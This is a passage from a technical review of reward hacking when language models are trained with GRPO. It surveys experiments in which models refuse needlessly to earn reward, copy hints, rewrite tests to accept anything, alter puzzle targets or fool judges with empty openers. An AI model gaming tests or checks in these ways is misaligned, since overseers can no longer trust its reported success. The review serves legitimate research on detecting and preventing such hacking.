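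A hack that raises the group's mean score does less harm to sound answers under pass-or-fail scoring than under open-ended scoring. With open-ended scores, if a sound answer scores 1, a hack scores 10 and six failures score 0, the mean is 1.375 and the sound answer gets a negative advantage. With pass-or-fail scores, the maximum is 1, so a passing answer can never fall below the mean. A false pass can shrink a sound answer's advantage, or reduce it to zero if every answer passes, but can't make it negative.

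### Errors that tend to occur together

A common argument for GRPO's robustness is that averaging over a group smooths out individual mistakes by the verifier. This works best when the mistakes are independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B gave to mathematics problems, and estimated a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight such answers carry as much information about the error rate as

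8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. This is what one would expect if a checker had trouble with certain kinds of notation, because answers to the same question usually share their notation.

Xin points out that errors will also cluster by question if some questions are simply harder to mark than others. Xin computed the correlation from the verdicts of rule-based checkers and did not use the human labels collected for another purpose in the paper. The correlation may therefore partly reflect how often the model's answers to one question are all right or all wrong. All eight marks were equal in about 65% of the groups, compared with an expected 9% if every question had the same pass rate. Varying difficulty alone could explain much of that gap. When Xin compared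 four rule-based checkers, each pair disagreed about the sign of at least one advantage in at most 0.83% of groups.

GRPO compares rewards within a group, so a checker error cancels if it lowers every rollout's reward equally, but is treated as a difference in quality if it lowers only some of them. Suppose a checker rejects every fraction. If all eight rollouts give the correct answer as a fraction, all eight fail, and the group provides no training signal but teaches the model nothing false. If four write 1/2 and four write 0.5, only the decimals pass, and training teaches the model to avoid fractions.

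### Gains from random rewards

If rewards are random, J is zero and GRPO should teach the model nothing on average. Yet *Spurious Rewards* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from the rewards that helped Qwen. In Rad and colleagues' test with J = 0, which amounts to a random reward, Qwen2.5-3B gained only 0.6 points on programming.

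Normalisation makes random marks look informative. With coin-toss marks and groups of eight, more than 99% of groups contain both passes and fails, and the advantages have an average size of 0.93. A perfect verifier produces advantages of the same size on questions that the model answers correctly half the time. The positive and negative advantages for an answer average out over many groups, but each update still changes the policy, and neither the reward nor the size of the updates shows that the marks are meaningless.

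*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to clipping. As the earlier example showed, clipping soon stops a rare token from becoming more likely but lets the probability of a common one increase further. Random rewards could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math models often reason in Python-like code without running it, and they do better on mathematics when they reason this way. Training on uninformative rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%.

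In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate an upper bound on the effect of clipping and conclude that it is too small to act as a learning signal. They find that clipping makes the policy more deterministic, which does not by itself make it more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They attribute these gains to the strength of the starting model, because a model that is usually right gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. This is a better explanation of why random rewards would do less harm to a strong model than of why they would improve it.

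Others suspect the benchmark, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct many MATH-500 problems from their opening words. Training with random rewards may therefore have helped it recall answers it had already seen. Gupta and Joshi report that the gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, and that only correct rewards gave stable improvement on a benchmark without such leaks. Chen and colleagues summarise an objection from Oertell and colleagues, who blame quirks of the training method and the evaluation, and found that random rewards sometimes made models worse. The evaluation can matter, since changing the prompt template alone nearly doubled the accuracy of a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model.

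Leaked problems can't be the whole explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards also improved models on some tasks outside mathematics, and concluded that the effect depends on how well a model's existing abilities fit the task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised.

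Mao and colleagues also tested the explanation from model strength. They took two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after the developers had begun training it on more carefully chosen data. Each version produced a set of rollouts, and both then trained on each set with the same random rewards. They ran every combination 16 times:

| Source of the rollouts | Version trained | Accuracy before | Best run | Mean gain in points |
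| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The later version gained more even when both versions learned from the same answers with the same marks. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance can't explain that difference, so something about the model being trained must matter too. Mao and colleagues call this property reachability, meaning how far a model can improve from its current state under a given kind of training.

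The best runs make the effect look more reliable than it was. When the later version trained on the earlier one's rollouts, the run that reached 80% accounted for nearly all of the mean gain, and the other fifteen improved by only about 0.4 points on average. Random rewards seem to change each run differently, and a few of those changes happen to help a lot. When the later version trained on its own rollouts, the gains were spread more widely across runs, averaging about 11.7 points even without the best run.

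A further experiment replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real questions rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy never went above 23%. Neither prompt contained a problem to solve, so training in the successful runs must have strengthened a general way of responding to mathematical instructions.

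The cause of the original Qwen gains is still disputed, but the results consistently show that GRPO can make a habit more common even when the reward doesn't measure whether the habit is useful. Writing code without running it seems to have helped Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, but it ruined the models that Egashira and colleagues trained on decimal sums with a verifier that rewarded the word "python". An improvement in accuracy under a doubtful verifier is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the verifier. *Spurious Rewards* recommends repeating such experiments with random rewards and with several model families, which would show how much of the improvement depended on correct marking.

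## How GRPO has fared in tests with exploitable rewards

GRPO compares answers within a group, which removes some verifier errors and amplifies others, so the arithmetic alone doesn't show whether it resists reward hacking better than similar algorithms. Few experiments have compared them directly. In one, models trained with GRPO hacked less than those trained with RLOO. In another, training a model with GRPO on faulty programming tests did little damage. In several other experiments, models trained with GRPO learned a hack thoroughly.

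### A refusal worth five points

The main evidence for resistance comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They used a deliberately flawed reward to train models that take both images and text. Each prompt paired an image with a request. Whether the request was harmless or risky, the reward was +5 for the exact refusal "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" and −1 for ordinary answers. A model could therefore get the highest reward by giving that refusal every time.

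The researchers trained Qwen3-VL models with two, four and eight billion parameters, using 500 prompts and groups of eight rollouts. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged the trained models' answers. It counted needless refusals and generic replies as hacking, but not proper refusals of risky requests.

GRPO's hacking rate was between 48% and 53% at all three model sizes, while RLOO's was 67% to 68%. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% in the smallest model to 48.5% in the middle one and 45.5% in the largest. That last rate was lower than any of GRPO's. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO as the safest choice when nobody knows how reliable the reward is.

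Although GRPO resisted hacking better than the other methods, the judge still scored its answers below those of the same model before reinforcement learning on 62% to 75% of prompts. The hacking rates may also understate how far the models collapsed. The judge accepted refusals of risky requests, so a model that refused everything would have a hacking rate below 100%. RLOO at every size and DAPO at the smallest size had rates between 67% and 68%, which would make sense if those models refused everything and about two-thirds of the test prompts were harmless. In that case, GRPO would have hacked on roughly three-quarters of the harmless prompts.

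The reward also had more levels than +5 and −1. An answer that contained "sorry" or "cannot" but not the exact sentence got +1, and any answer longer than 15 words lost half a point for every five extra words. A helpful 100-word answer would therefore score −9.5, while a useless 15-word answer would score −1. That difference is larger than the six points between the useless answer and the rewarded refusal, so much of the pressure was towards brevity. Unlike a pass-or-fail reward, the graded scores could also lead a model step by step from long answers to short ones, then to refusals, and finally to the exact sentence.

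### Resistance or slow learning

Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's normalisation dilutes extreme rewards, while RLOO passes them on at full strength. The advantages that each algorithm would give to a single high-scoring rollout in a group of eight, leaving out the length penalty, show when this is true:

| Score of one rollout | Score of the other seven | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
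| +5 (exact refusal) | −1 | 2.65 | 6 |
| +1 (similar refusal) | −1 | 2.65 | 2 |
| 1 (pass) | 0 (fail) | 2.65 | 1 |

GRPO gives an advantage of 2.65 each time because dividing by the standard deviation removes the reward's scale. That is less than half of RLOO's advantage for the exact refusal, but more than twice RLOO's advantage for a lone pass under a pass-or-fail reward. If the size of the advantage explained the result, models trained with GRPO should learn to hack faster than those trained with RLOO when the reward is pass or fail.

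GRPO also learned most slowly. In the two-billion-parameter model, RLOO reached a high reward first, then DAPO, then GRPO. The reward gave no credit for doing the task well, so a model that learned faster from it also hacked faster. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether GRPO resists hacking or had only made less progress when training stopped.

A low hacking rate can mean that a model has hardly changed, as *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) illustrates. In its programming task, a model trained with GRPO could pass by defining its own test function. Without regularisation, the model hacked in 49.8% of its answers when the prompt began the same way as in training. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the hack but also kept accuracy within three points of the untrained model's. The paper's own regulariser reduced hacking to almost zero and kept most of the accuracy gain. Comparisons of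 algorithms therefore need to report accuracy as well as hacking rates.

Reward scale alone may not explain why GRPO was slow. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the AdamW optimiser makes training with methods like GRPO largely insensitive to the scale of the reward. AdamW divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of how large its recent gradients have been. Multiplying every reward by ten makes both the gradient and this estimate ten times larger, so the update hardly changes. If the runs used AdamW, which is the usual choice, RLOO's larger advantages would not by themselves have made it learn faster.

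However, AdamW cancels only a factor that scales the whole gradient. RLOO gives a lone exact refusal three times the advantage of a lone similar one, while GRPO gives both the same advantage. RLOO's updates therefore depend more on groups that contain the exact sentence than GRPO's do, regardless of the optimiser.

When rewards differ by several points, GRPO's normalisation also changes the balance between reward and KL penalty, because it shrinks the part of the update that comes from the reward but not the part that comes from the penalty. AdamW rescales both parts together, so it can't restore the balance. All the runs set the penalty's strength to 0.04, and this setting may therefore have held GRPO closer to its starting point than RLOO. The RLOO runs also subtracted the penalty from the reward itself, unlike the GRPO runs.

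Normalisation alone doesn't easily explain DAPO's results. Like GRPO, the published version of DAPO divides by the standard deviation, yet the smallest model hacked about as often with DAPO as with RLOO. Yao and colleagues credit DAPO's improvement in larger models to its separate upper and lower clipping limits. Their settings list only one limit, 0.2, so it isn't clear that the runs used separate limits. If they didn't, DAPO may have differed from GRPO mainly in how it weighted the tokens of long and short answers.

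With this reward, these settings and this amount of training, models trained with GRPO hacked less than models trained with RLOO at every size tested. The comparison doesn't show that GRPO's normalisation protects models from hacking in general.

### Faulty tests that did little damage

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* gives a different kind of evidence for resistance because its verifier errors came from programming tests that developers already use. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 short Python exercises from MBPP. Half the runs used the benchmark's original tests, about three per exercise. The others used about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Each condition had five seeds, 400 training steps and no KL penalty. A plan preregistered before training began set the threshold for a harmful effect at a 1.5-point gap in accuracy on held-out problems.

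Models trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward than the other group. On held-out problems scored with the larger set of tests, the two groups' accuracy differed by only 0.20 points. The upper confidence bound on that difference was 0.75 points, half the preregistered threshold.

Only part of the additional reward went to bad code. An audit of all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the larger set confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Many of the others had failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, time limits or similar problems.

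The original tests gave GRPO a chance to reinforce wrong programs. In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program failed the larger set of tests, so all the positive advantage went to those programs. But their share of the rewarded programs hardly changed, averaging 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last.

The errors probably failed to spread because they had little in common. In the exercise that produced the most persistent errors, the 55 programs that the audit confirmed as wrong were all different. A mistake in one exercise also has no obvious use in another. Untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, which suggests that the original tests accepted existing errors and that training did not teach new ones.

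Replications with a DeepSeek model and a Llama model, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, also found no growth in the share of false positives, and neither did later 800-step runs of both models. The Llama result is weaker because its test had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points.

Both groups of Qwen models also improved by less than three points on held-out MBPP problems after 400 steps, so there was little learning for the faulty tests to disrupt. A longer run or a more capable model might have shown a larger difference. The experiment used only GRPO, so its results may be due more to these tests than to the algorithm.

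### Runs in which GRPO learned the hack

The most dramatic result against GRPO comes from Moya and colleagues, who gave a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, six digits and a table for replacing each digit with two others. The full answer had 12 digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt also contained a hint with the correct last two digits and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying the hint.

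Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and failing answers. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds, with 16 rollouts per round and no KL penalty. The averages over five seeds were:

| Measure on test problems | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed the verifier | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Wrong, as a share of passing answers | 56.2% | 97.8% |

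The pattern was the same across all five seeds and in runs that started from a different mixture of examples, where correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%. Training with GRPO for only 320 rollouts eliminated almost all of the model's accuracy.

These conditions were close to ideal for hacking because the model had practised copying the hint, every prompt supplied one, and more than half of the passing answers were already wrong. The result shows that group comparison doesn't stop a hack that is already common, but it can't show how often GRPO would discover such a hack without help.

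When Wang, Joshi and colleagues tested their detector, TRACE, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to exploit a loophole under both RLOO and GRPO. They were checking whether TRACE still worked with GRPO, so they did not measure which algorithm led to hacking sooner or more often. The result shows that GRPO does not make a model immune to reward hacking, but hacking may still emerge faster under one algorithm than the other.

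The experiments with planted arithmetic errors test the normalisation explanation better because their rewards were pass or fail. For the main runs, Egashira and colleagues used a version of GRPO that weights tokens as DAPO does. They found similar outcomes with Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and with SAPO, which replaces the hard clipping limit with a gradual one. If dividing by the standard deviation protected models from hacking, the outcomes with Dr. GRPO should have been clearly worse.

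Those three algorithms all still compare answers within a group, so the similarity is little evidence of how GRPO would compare with PPO, which uses a learned value model as its baseline.

### Conditions that mattered more than the algorithm

GRPO's hacking rate ranges from almost zero to almost 100% across these experiments. That range is far wider than the gap between GRPO and RLOO in the refusal test, so the task, the model and its earlier training probably matter more than the choice between these two algorithms.

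A hack spreads most easily when the model can produce it and it works on many prompts. Copying a hint or repeating a refusal meets both conditions, while a particular programming mistake usually works on only one exercise. Making a reusable hack harder may only delay it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues hid a leaked answer behind a short calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct took longer to exploit the leak when the calculation had more steps, but it eventually earned nearly full reward in every version.

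Earlier training can teach a model a hack that reinforcement learning would not have found, as Khalifa and colleagues showed in their number-puzzle experiments. The few hacks in their fine-tuning data came from a stronger model, which sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution. The researchers had kept only examples that passed the tests, a common way of cleaning such data, but this did not remove the hacks because they also passed.

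Fine-tuning also seems to have influenced which hack a model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was fine-tuned on the examples, almost always rewrote the test to accept anything. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack from GRPO alone, changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

The proportion of contaminated examples may matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20% of the time after fine-tuning on the full dataset, which contained roughly 190 hacks among 15,599 examples. When Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples, 100 of which contained the hack, it hacked about 80% of the time. The larger dataset also contained far more honest solutions, so the model may have hacked less because it had become better at the puzzle.

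A hack gives a model less of an advantage when the model can also earn reward by doing the task. Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained on hard mathematics problems to encourage their models to explore the loophole. In Prime Intellect's writing experiments, a hidden word spread more slowly when the model could still improve its score on the visible task.

Models sometimes learn to exploit the reward even when they can earn it honestly. Moya and colleagues' model already solved 30.5% of its problems correctly, but copying was more common and took over. Khalifa and colleagues saw some models start tampering when their performance on the puzzle stopped improving, while others abandoned correct solutions they could previously find.

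Larger models do not consistently hack less, although the hacking rate did fall with size in a separate set of GRPO runs by Yao and colleagues. Their reward depended on the type of request and whether the model refused, but not on whether the answer was right. The hacking rate was 42.6% at two billion parameters, 33.2% at four billion, 19.1% at eight billion and 18.3% at 32 billion. Even the largest model answered 54.9% of prompts worse than it had before reinforcement learning.

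The number puzzles showed the opposite pattern. After fine-tuning on the full contaminated dataset, the two largest Qwen models hacked in most of their answers, while Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%. But size did not reliably predict hacking even here, since Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all. A larger model may be better both at doing the task and at learning a rare hack from a few examples, and which ability matters more could depend on the task.

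The random seed can decide whether a run finds a hack that is rare at the start. Li and colleagues did ten MATH runs that differed only in their seed, and five collapsed. In Moya and colleagues' test, where copying was already common, the runs collapsed with all five seeds.

Yao and colleagues report one hacking rate for each combination of algorithm and model size, but not how much it varied across seeds. The gap between GRPO and RLOO appeared at all three sizes, so it is unlikely to be pure chance. The evidence for DAPO's fall from 67.2% to 45.5% is weaker because it depends on the order of only three results.

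### Limits of the evidence

Most of these experiments used Qwen models, but Llama-3.1-8B, one of the exceptions, was resistant to tampering. A result from one model family may therefore reflect how its developers trained it, as well as the reinforcement learning algorithm.

The models were also small. The direct comparison of GRPO, RLOO and DAPO used models with at most eight billion parameters, and none of the experiments in this section trained a model with more than 32 billion. A more capable model could solve more problems honestly, but it could also find hacks that these models never sampled. These experiments don't show which effect would be stronger in the largest current models.

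The experiments differ too much to compare their hacking rates directly or combine them into a single estimate. Yao and colleagues counted needless refusals, Khalifa and colleagues counted tampering, and Moya and colleagues compared the verifier's marks with an exact check. Some researchers chose the hack and made it easy to find, while the programming tests contained errors that nobody had planted.

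Direct comparisons between GRPO and other algorithms are the rarest kind of evidence. The comparison that favours GRPO over RLOO used a graded reward on which a model could score highly only by exploiting it. The experiments with planted errors used pass-or-fail rewards, but compared only close variants of GRPO. None of these experiments compared GRPO with PPO.

A better comparison would give every algorithm the same starting model and the same faulty pass-or-fail verifier, on a task that the model could also learn to do properly. It would use many seeds and compare true accuracy at equal levels of verifier reward, as well as after equal numbers of steps. Higher true accuracy at the same verifier reward would be evidence that GRPO resists reward hacking, while taking longer to reach the same high reward and low accuracy would only show that the model learns to hack more slowly under GRPO.

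## Whether denser rewards, stricter checks or audits reduce the hacking

Most proposed fixes for reward hacking change the reward rather than the algorithm. For example, scoring each step of an answer can give the model more guidance than a single mark at the end. But each added score comes from another imperfect check, which the model can also learn to exploit.

### A small bonus in a group that fails

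Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested an added reward that looked too small to do harm. Qwen3 models carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a home, with up to 50 actions per attempt. An attempt earned 10 for success and 0 for failure. Because successes were sparse, Wang also rewarded the models for predicting what they would observe next. If Φₜ is the accuracy of the prediction at step t, on a scale from 0 to 1, that step earned

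λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

with λ = 0.1. Over a whole attempt, the terms in between cancel, which leaves λ times the difference between the last accuracy and the first. The total can't exceed 0.1, or one-hundredth of the reward for success.

GRPO removes this safeguard when every attempt in a group fails. The task reward is then the same for all of them and cancels. Apart from a small penalty for invalid actions, only the prediction reward still differs. If sᵢ is the total change in accuracy during attempt i, and s̄ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation of these changes, the advantage is approximately

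(λsᵢ − λs̄) / (λσ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σ

and λ cancels. Four failed attempts with bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Bonuses ten times as large would give the same advantages. (Wang's software normalised individual steps instead of whole attempts, but λ cancels there too.)

The ALFWorld runs that kept this reward under ordinary GRPO all collapsed. The models learned to predict their observations perfectly, used all 50 actions and completed almost no tasks. Wang calls this the dark room, after an old puzzle about why an agent that wants to avoid surprise wouldn't simply stay in a dark room. Lowering λ to 0.01 did not help. The runs with the four-billion-parameter model separate the possible causes:

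| Added reward | Change to GRPO | Success late in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 49.5% |
| Prediction | None | 1.0% |
| Random numbers with similar variation | None | 23.4% |
| Prediction | Drops groups in which every attempt fails | 39.6% |
| Prediction | No division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| None | No division by the standard deviation | 52.6% |

Removing the division by the standard deviation prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward then contributed nothing. Random rewards slowed learning without driving success to zero, presumably because the model had no way to raise them. A reward for expressed confidence did no damage, because the model soon earned it everywhere, so it cancelled out within each group. Most settings were run with one seed, so differences of a few points mean little.

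Removing the division before a run collapsed also worked better than removing it afterward. When Wang removed it 70 steps after one run had collapsed, success stayed at zero in all eleven later tests. These were long tasks with many actions, but the same cancellation occurs when every short answer in a group fails.

### Rewards for the shape of the reasoning

A search over many reward functions gives a wider view of what added rewards do. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write 50 of them. They added each in turn to three fixed rewards for format and correctness, then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO for 500 steps. They report F1 scores, which their definitions make a simple function of accuracy, so the results convert directly:

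| Rewards added to the fixed three | F1 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.609 | 43.8% |
| Worst single reward | 0.059 | about 3% |
| Second worst | 0.105 | about 6% |
| Third worst | 0.172 | about 9% |
| Five chosen at random, including the worst | 0.047 | 2.4% |
| Best single reward | 0.787 | 64.9% |
| Best combination of five | 0.795 | 66.0% |

Judging by their names, the three worst rewards concerned efficiency, leaking the answer during the reasoning, and the length of the reasoning. Ahmadi and colleagues attribute the poor results to heavy penalties that applied whether or not the answer was correct and dominated training before the model had found any high-scoring behaviour. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by weakening the penalties.

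The best single reward also measured a surface pattern: it gave 3 points for at least three non-empty lines of reasoning, regardless of the answer. It probably helped because writing out steps makes a small model more accurate at arithmetic, and because the fixed rewards still checked the result. In Egashira and colleagues' terms, the pattern had a positive conditional advantage.

Ahmadi and colleagues checked for padding by counting lines. Correct answers averaged 6.47 lines and incorrect ones 5.51, which is evidence against the simplest kind of padding, though a model could still pad every answer a little. They also ranked the rewards on the same test questions used for the final results. This probably inflates the scores of the top-ranked rewards, but a gain of 21 points is far larger than the variation between seeds. The search took about 40 hours on one consumer graphics card.

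### Step scores as a fallback

A trainer can also restrict when the extra score applies. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, leave GRPO unchanged whenever a group contains both passes and fails. If every answer fails, a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. Step j then receives the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps:

cⱼ = rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + r_S

where S is the number of steps. The trainer subtracts the group's average of these sums, divides by their standard deviation and gives the result to every token in the step. Early steps therefore get credit for the reasoning they lead to.

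The gap that VeriGate fills is large. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed every attempt on 45.6% of problems in the MATH dataset, and one pass of GRPO through the data reduced this only to 39.9%. Some results for this model were:

| Training signal | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass-or-fail marks (GRPO) | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% |
| Product of the step scores | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% |
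| Step-by-step credit on every problem | 67.7% | 34.0% | 7.2% |
| Marks, with the product only when every answer fails | 71.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% |

Replacing the verifier with step scores led to hacking. The scores rose quickly while the model's answers got no better, and some responses presented careful-looking steps built around a basic error. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar case in which 43% of the gain in a process reward disappeared when the same responses were rephrased. But a seven-billion-parameter model trained on the product of the step scores stayed within about three points of GRPO on every benchmark, so how much performance suffers depends on the model.

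VeriGate's gains are modest. Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% and 12%, but these are averages of relative gains. Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose by about 3.0 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. Most of the smaller model's gain came from AMC, a set of competition problems. Dr. GRPO scored 44.4% on MATH-500, higher than VeriGate.

VeriGate also applies an imperfect dense score to groups whose answers would otherwise all receive the same reward, which is where Wang's bonus caused harm, and it scales the score up in the same way. It may have avoided collapse because a model has to write plausible mathematics to raise its step scores, and because the verifier alone still sets the rewards in groups with both passing and failing answers. The risk remains because step scores matched correctness worst on the hardest problems, where VeriGate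 relies on them most.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that VeriGate is unaffected by any scoring bias that shifts or rescales all the summed scores in a group equally. But a bias that adds a fixed amount to each step's score raises the sums more for answers with more steps, so the method could reward unnecessary steps. It also requires running a seven-billion-parameter scorer on every group that fails, and it was tested only in mathematics and only against the biases of process reward models.

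### The case for a binary reward

Some researchers argue that coarse rewards are harder to exploit than fine-grained ones. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to reduce factual errors in Qwen3 models. A larger model checked each response against documents retrieved from the web and gave 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The paper compared this binary reward with VeriScore, a continuous reward that splits a response into claims and measures the share that the documents support.

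A share of claims is easy to inflate. A response with six true claims and four false ones scores 0.6, and adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises it to 0.8. The binary reward gives 0 in both cases. The results for the eight-billion-parameter model fit this argument:

| Measure | Before training | Continuous reward | Binary reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incorrect claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
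| Incorrect short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten general benchmarks | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

After training with the binary reward, the model made 13.6 claims per biography instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. With the continuous reward, it tended to make general statements that were trivially true.

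Two further comparisons separate the effect of the reward's form from that of the checking method. When Chen and colleagues kept the same checking model but asked it for a rating from 0 to 10, the policy exploited the checker's bias toward certain styles. When they instead turned VeriScore into a pass-or-fail mark, with a pass at 0.5, answer quality still fell. Padding can also beat such a threshold. A response with four true claims and six false ones fails, but adding five trivial true claims makes it pass. The binary mark therefore helped only when the check itself was hard to pad.

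The binary reward has its own loophole, because a response that makes few claims is unlikely to contradict anything. With a KL penalty of 0.001, one model learned to give very short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty prevented this. "I don't know" also always passes. On a question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time, an attempt earns 0.9 on average and abstaining earns 1, so the reward alone favours abstaining on everything.

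The penalty kept that tendency within useful limits. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the larger model abstained 55.2% of the time. Incorrect answers fell from 71% of all questions to 27%, while correct ones fell only from about 20% to 18%. Chen and colleagues planned to stop any run whose score on a general benchmark dropped by more than 10%, so the results don't show what longer training would do.

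The method needs a 32-billion-parameter checker and retrieved documents for every prompt, although checking the whole response at once was two to four times as fast as checking each claim. Its tests covered factual errors in one family of models.

### What sparsity explains

These experiments suggest that sparsity and faulty checks cause different parts of the problem. Sparse rewards leave many groups without a signal and make it hard to credit the right step, so learning is slow. A faulty check determines which shortcut the model learns. Egashira and colleagues' models learned arithmetic well from pass-or-fail rewards when the verifier was correct, while the dense rewards in Wang's and Ahmadi's experiments could ruin a model.

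Sparse rewards give a faulty check more influence, because one false pass or one small bonus can receive all of a group's positive credit. Extra feedback can reduce that influence only if raising the new score is at least as hard for the model as doing the task.

### Stricter judges and better tests

The direct remedy for a faulty check is to repair it. In the *AdvJudge-Zero* experiments, where half of the runs on MATH collapsed, the experimenters searched for strings that fooled the judge and fine-tuned it to reject them. According to Gupta and Joshi, this cut the average number of false positives over ten MATH runs from 655 to 42, and the median from 168 to 40. None of the eight runs that had collapsed on the two datasets collapsed with the new judge.

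Another search found new strings that the repaired judges passed between 8.75% and 31% of the time. The small policy did not produce these strings during training, but a more capable one might. The repair requires a search and a round of fine-tuning for each judge. The training runs tested it on only one combination of policy and judge, against empty answers and short meaningless strings.

Zhao and colleagues, who reported the "Thought Process:" collapse, similarly trained a judge on truncated responses labelled as wrong, which reduced its false-positive rate on known openers to 0.1%. They tested the judge only on fixed responses and did not use it as the reward for training a policy, which might have found new openers that fooled it.

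The type of verifier may matter as much as its training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which verifiers that write out their judgement were fooled by simple patterns up to 77.9% of the time, even after fine-tuning, while verifiers that only output a classification stayed robust. During reinforcement learning, a policy hacked a fine-tuned verifier that wrote out its judgement but not one that only output a classification.

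Using a generally stronger judge may not prevent reward hacking. In another study, policies trained against judges that reason before deciding learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation. One policy won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark, and would have looked excellent if evaluated with a similar judge.

Making a checker more accurate on ordinary answers brings modest gains. Replacing a rule-based mathematics checker with a far more accurate model added 0.8 points to the trained policy's accuracy. Combining rules with a model added 2.3 points but made training take 25.7% longer. Both changes helped mainly by accepting correct answers in unusual notation that the rules had rejected, so they are weak evidence about hacking.

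Repairs aimed at a known loophole work well, but each applies to only one type of task. Renaming the objects in a logic task exposes answers that only list labels, and making the wrong options more tempting reduces lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. For the faulty MBPP tests, checking 16 sampled programs per exercise predicted where wrong code would pass, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of those false positives. The statistical corrections for noisy marks don't require the developer to know the loophole, but they assume that errors are random.

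### Why training records cannot reveal wrong passes

Moya and colleagues prove a limit on how well a developer can detect hacking by watching the training run instead of using a better check. They compare two possible worlds with the same prompts, model and verifier. In one, every passing answer is correct, while in the other some are wrong. The verifier gives the same marks in both, so training produces the same updates and records, apart from chance.

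An alarm that uses only these records goes off equally often in both worlds, even if the records include every answer, mark, probability and gradient. If it detects hacking 90% of the time in the second world, it also raises a false alarm 90% of the time in the first.

Even when some passing answers are known to be wrong, the records don't show which ones. For any answer, two possible sets of true labels fit the records equally well but disagree about that answer. A correction based on the records alone therefore can't guarantee fewer wrong passes without risking correct answers, because an update that helps under one set of labels would do harm under the other.

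The result concerns guarantees, so warning signs can still be useful in practice. Anyone who reads "Thought Process:" thousands of times can see that the answers are empty, but that reader is using information about correctness that the verifier did not supply, namely what an answer to the question should contain.

### Correcting the update with audits

An audit checks whether a passing answer is correct, which the pass-or-fail reward alone doesn't show. The simplest correction would be to reduce the probability of every wrong answer the audit finds. This can also make correct answers less likely, because the same parameters produce all of the model's answers.

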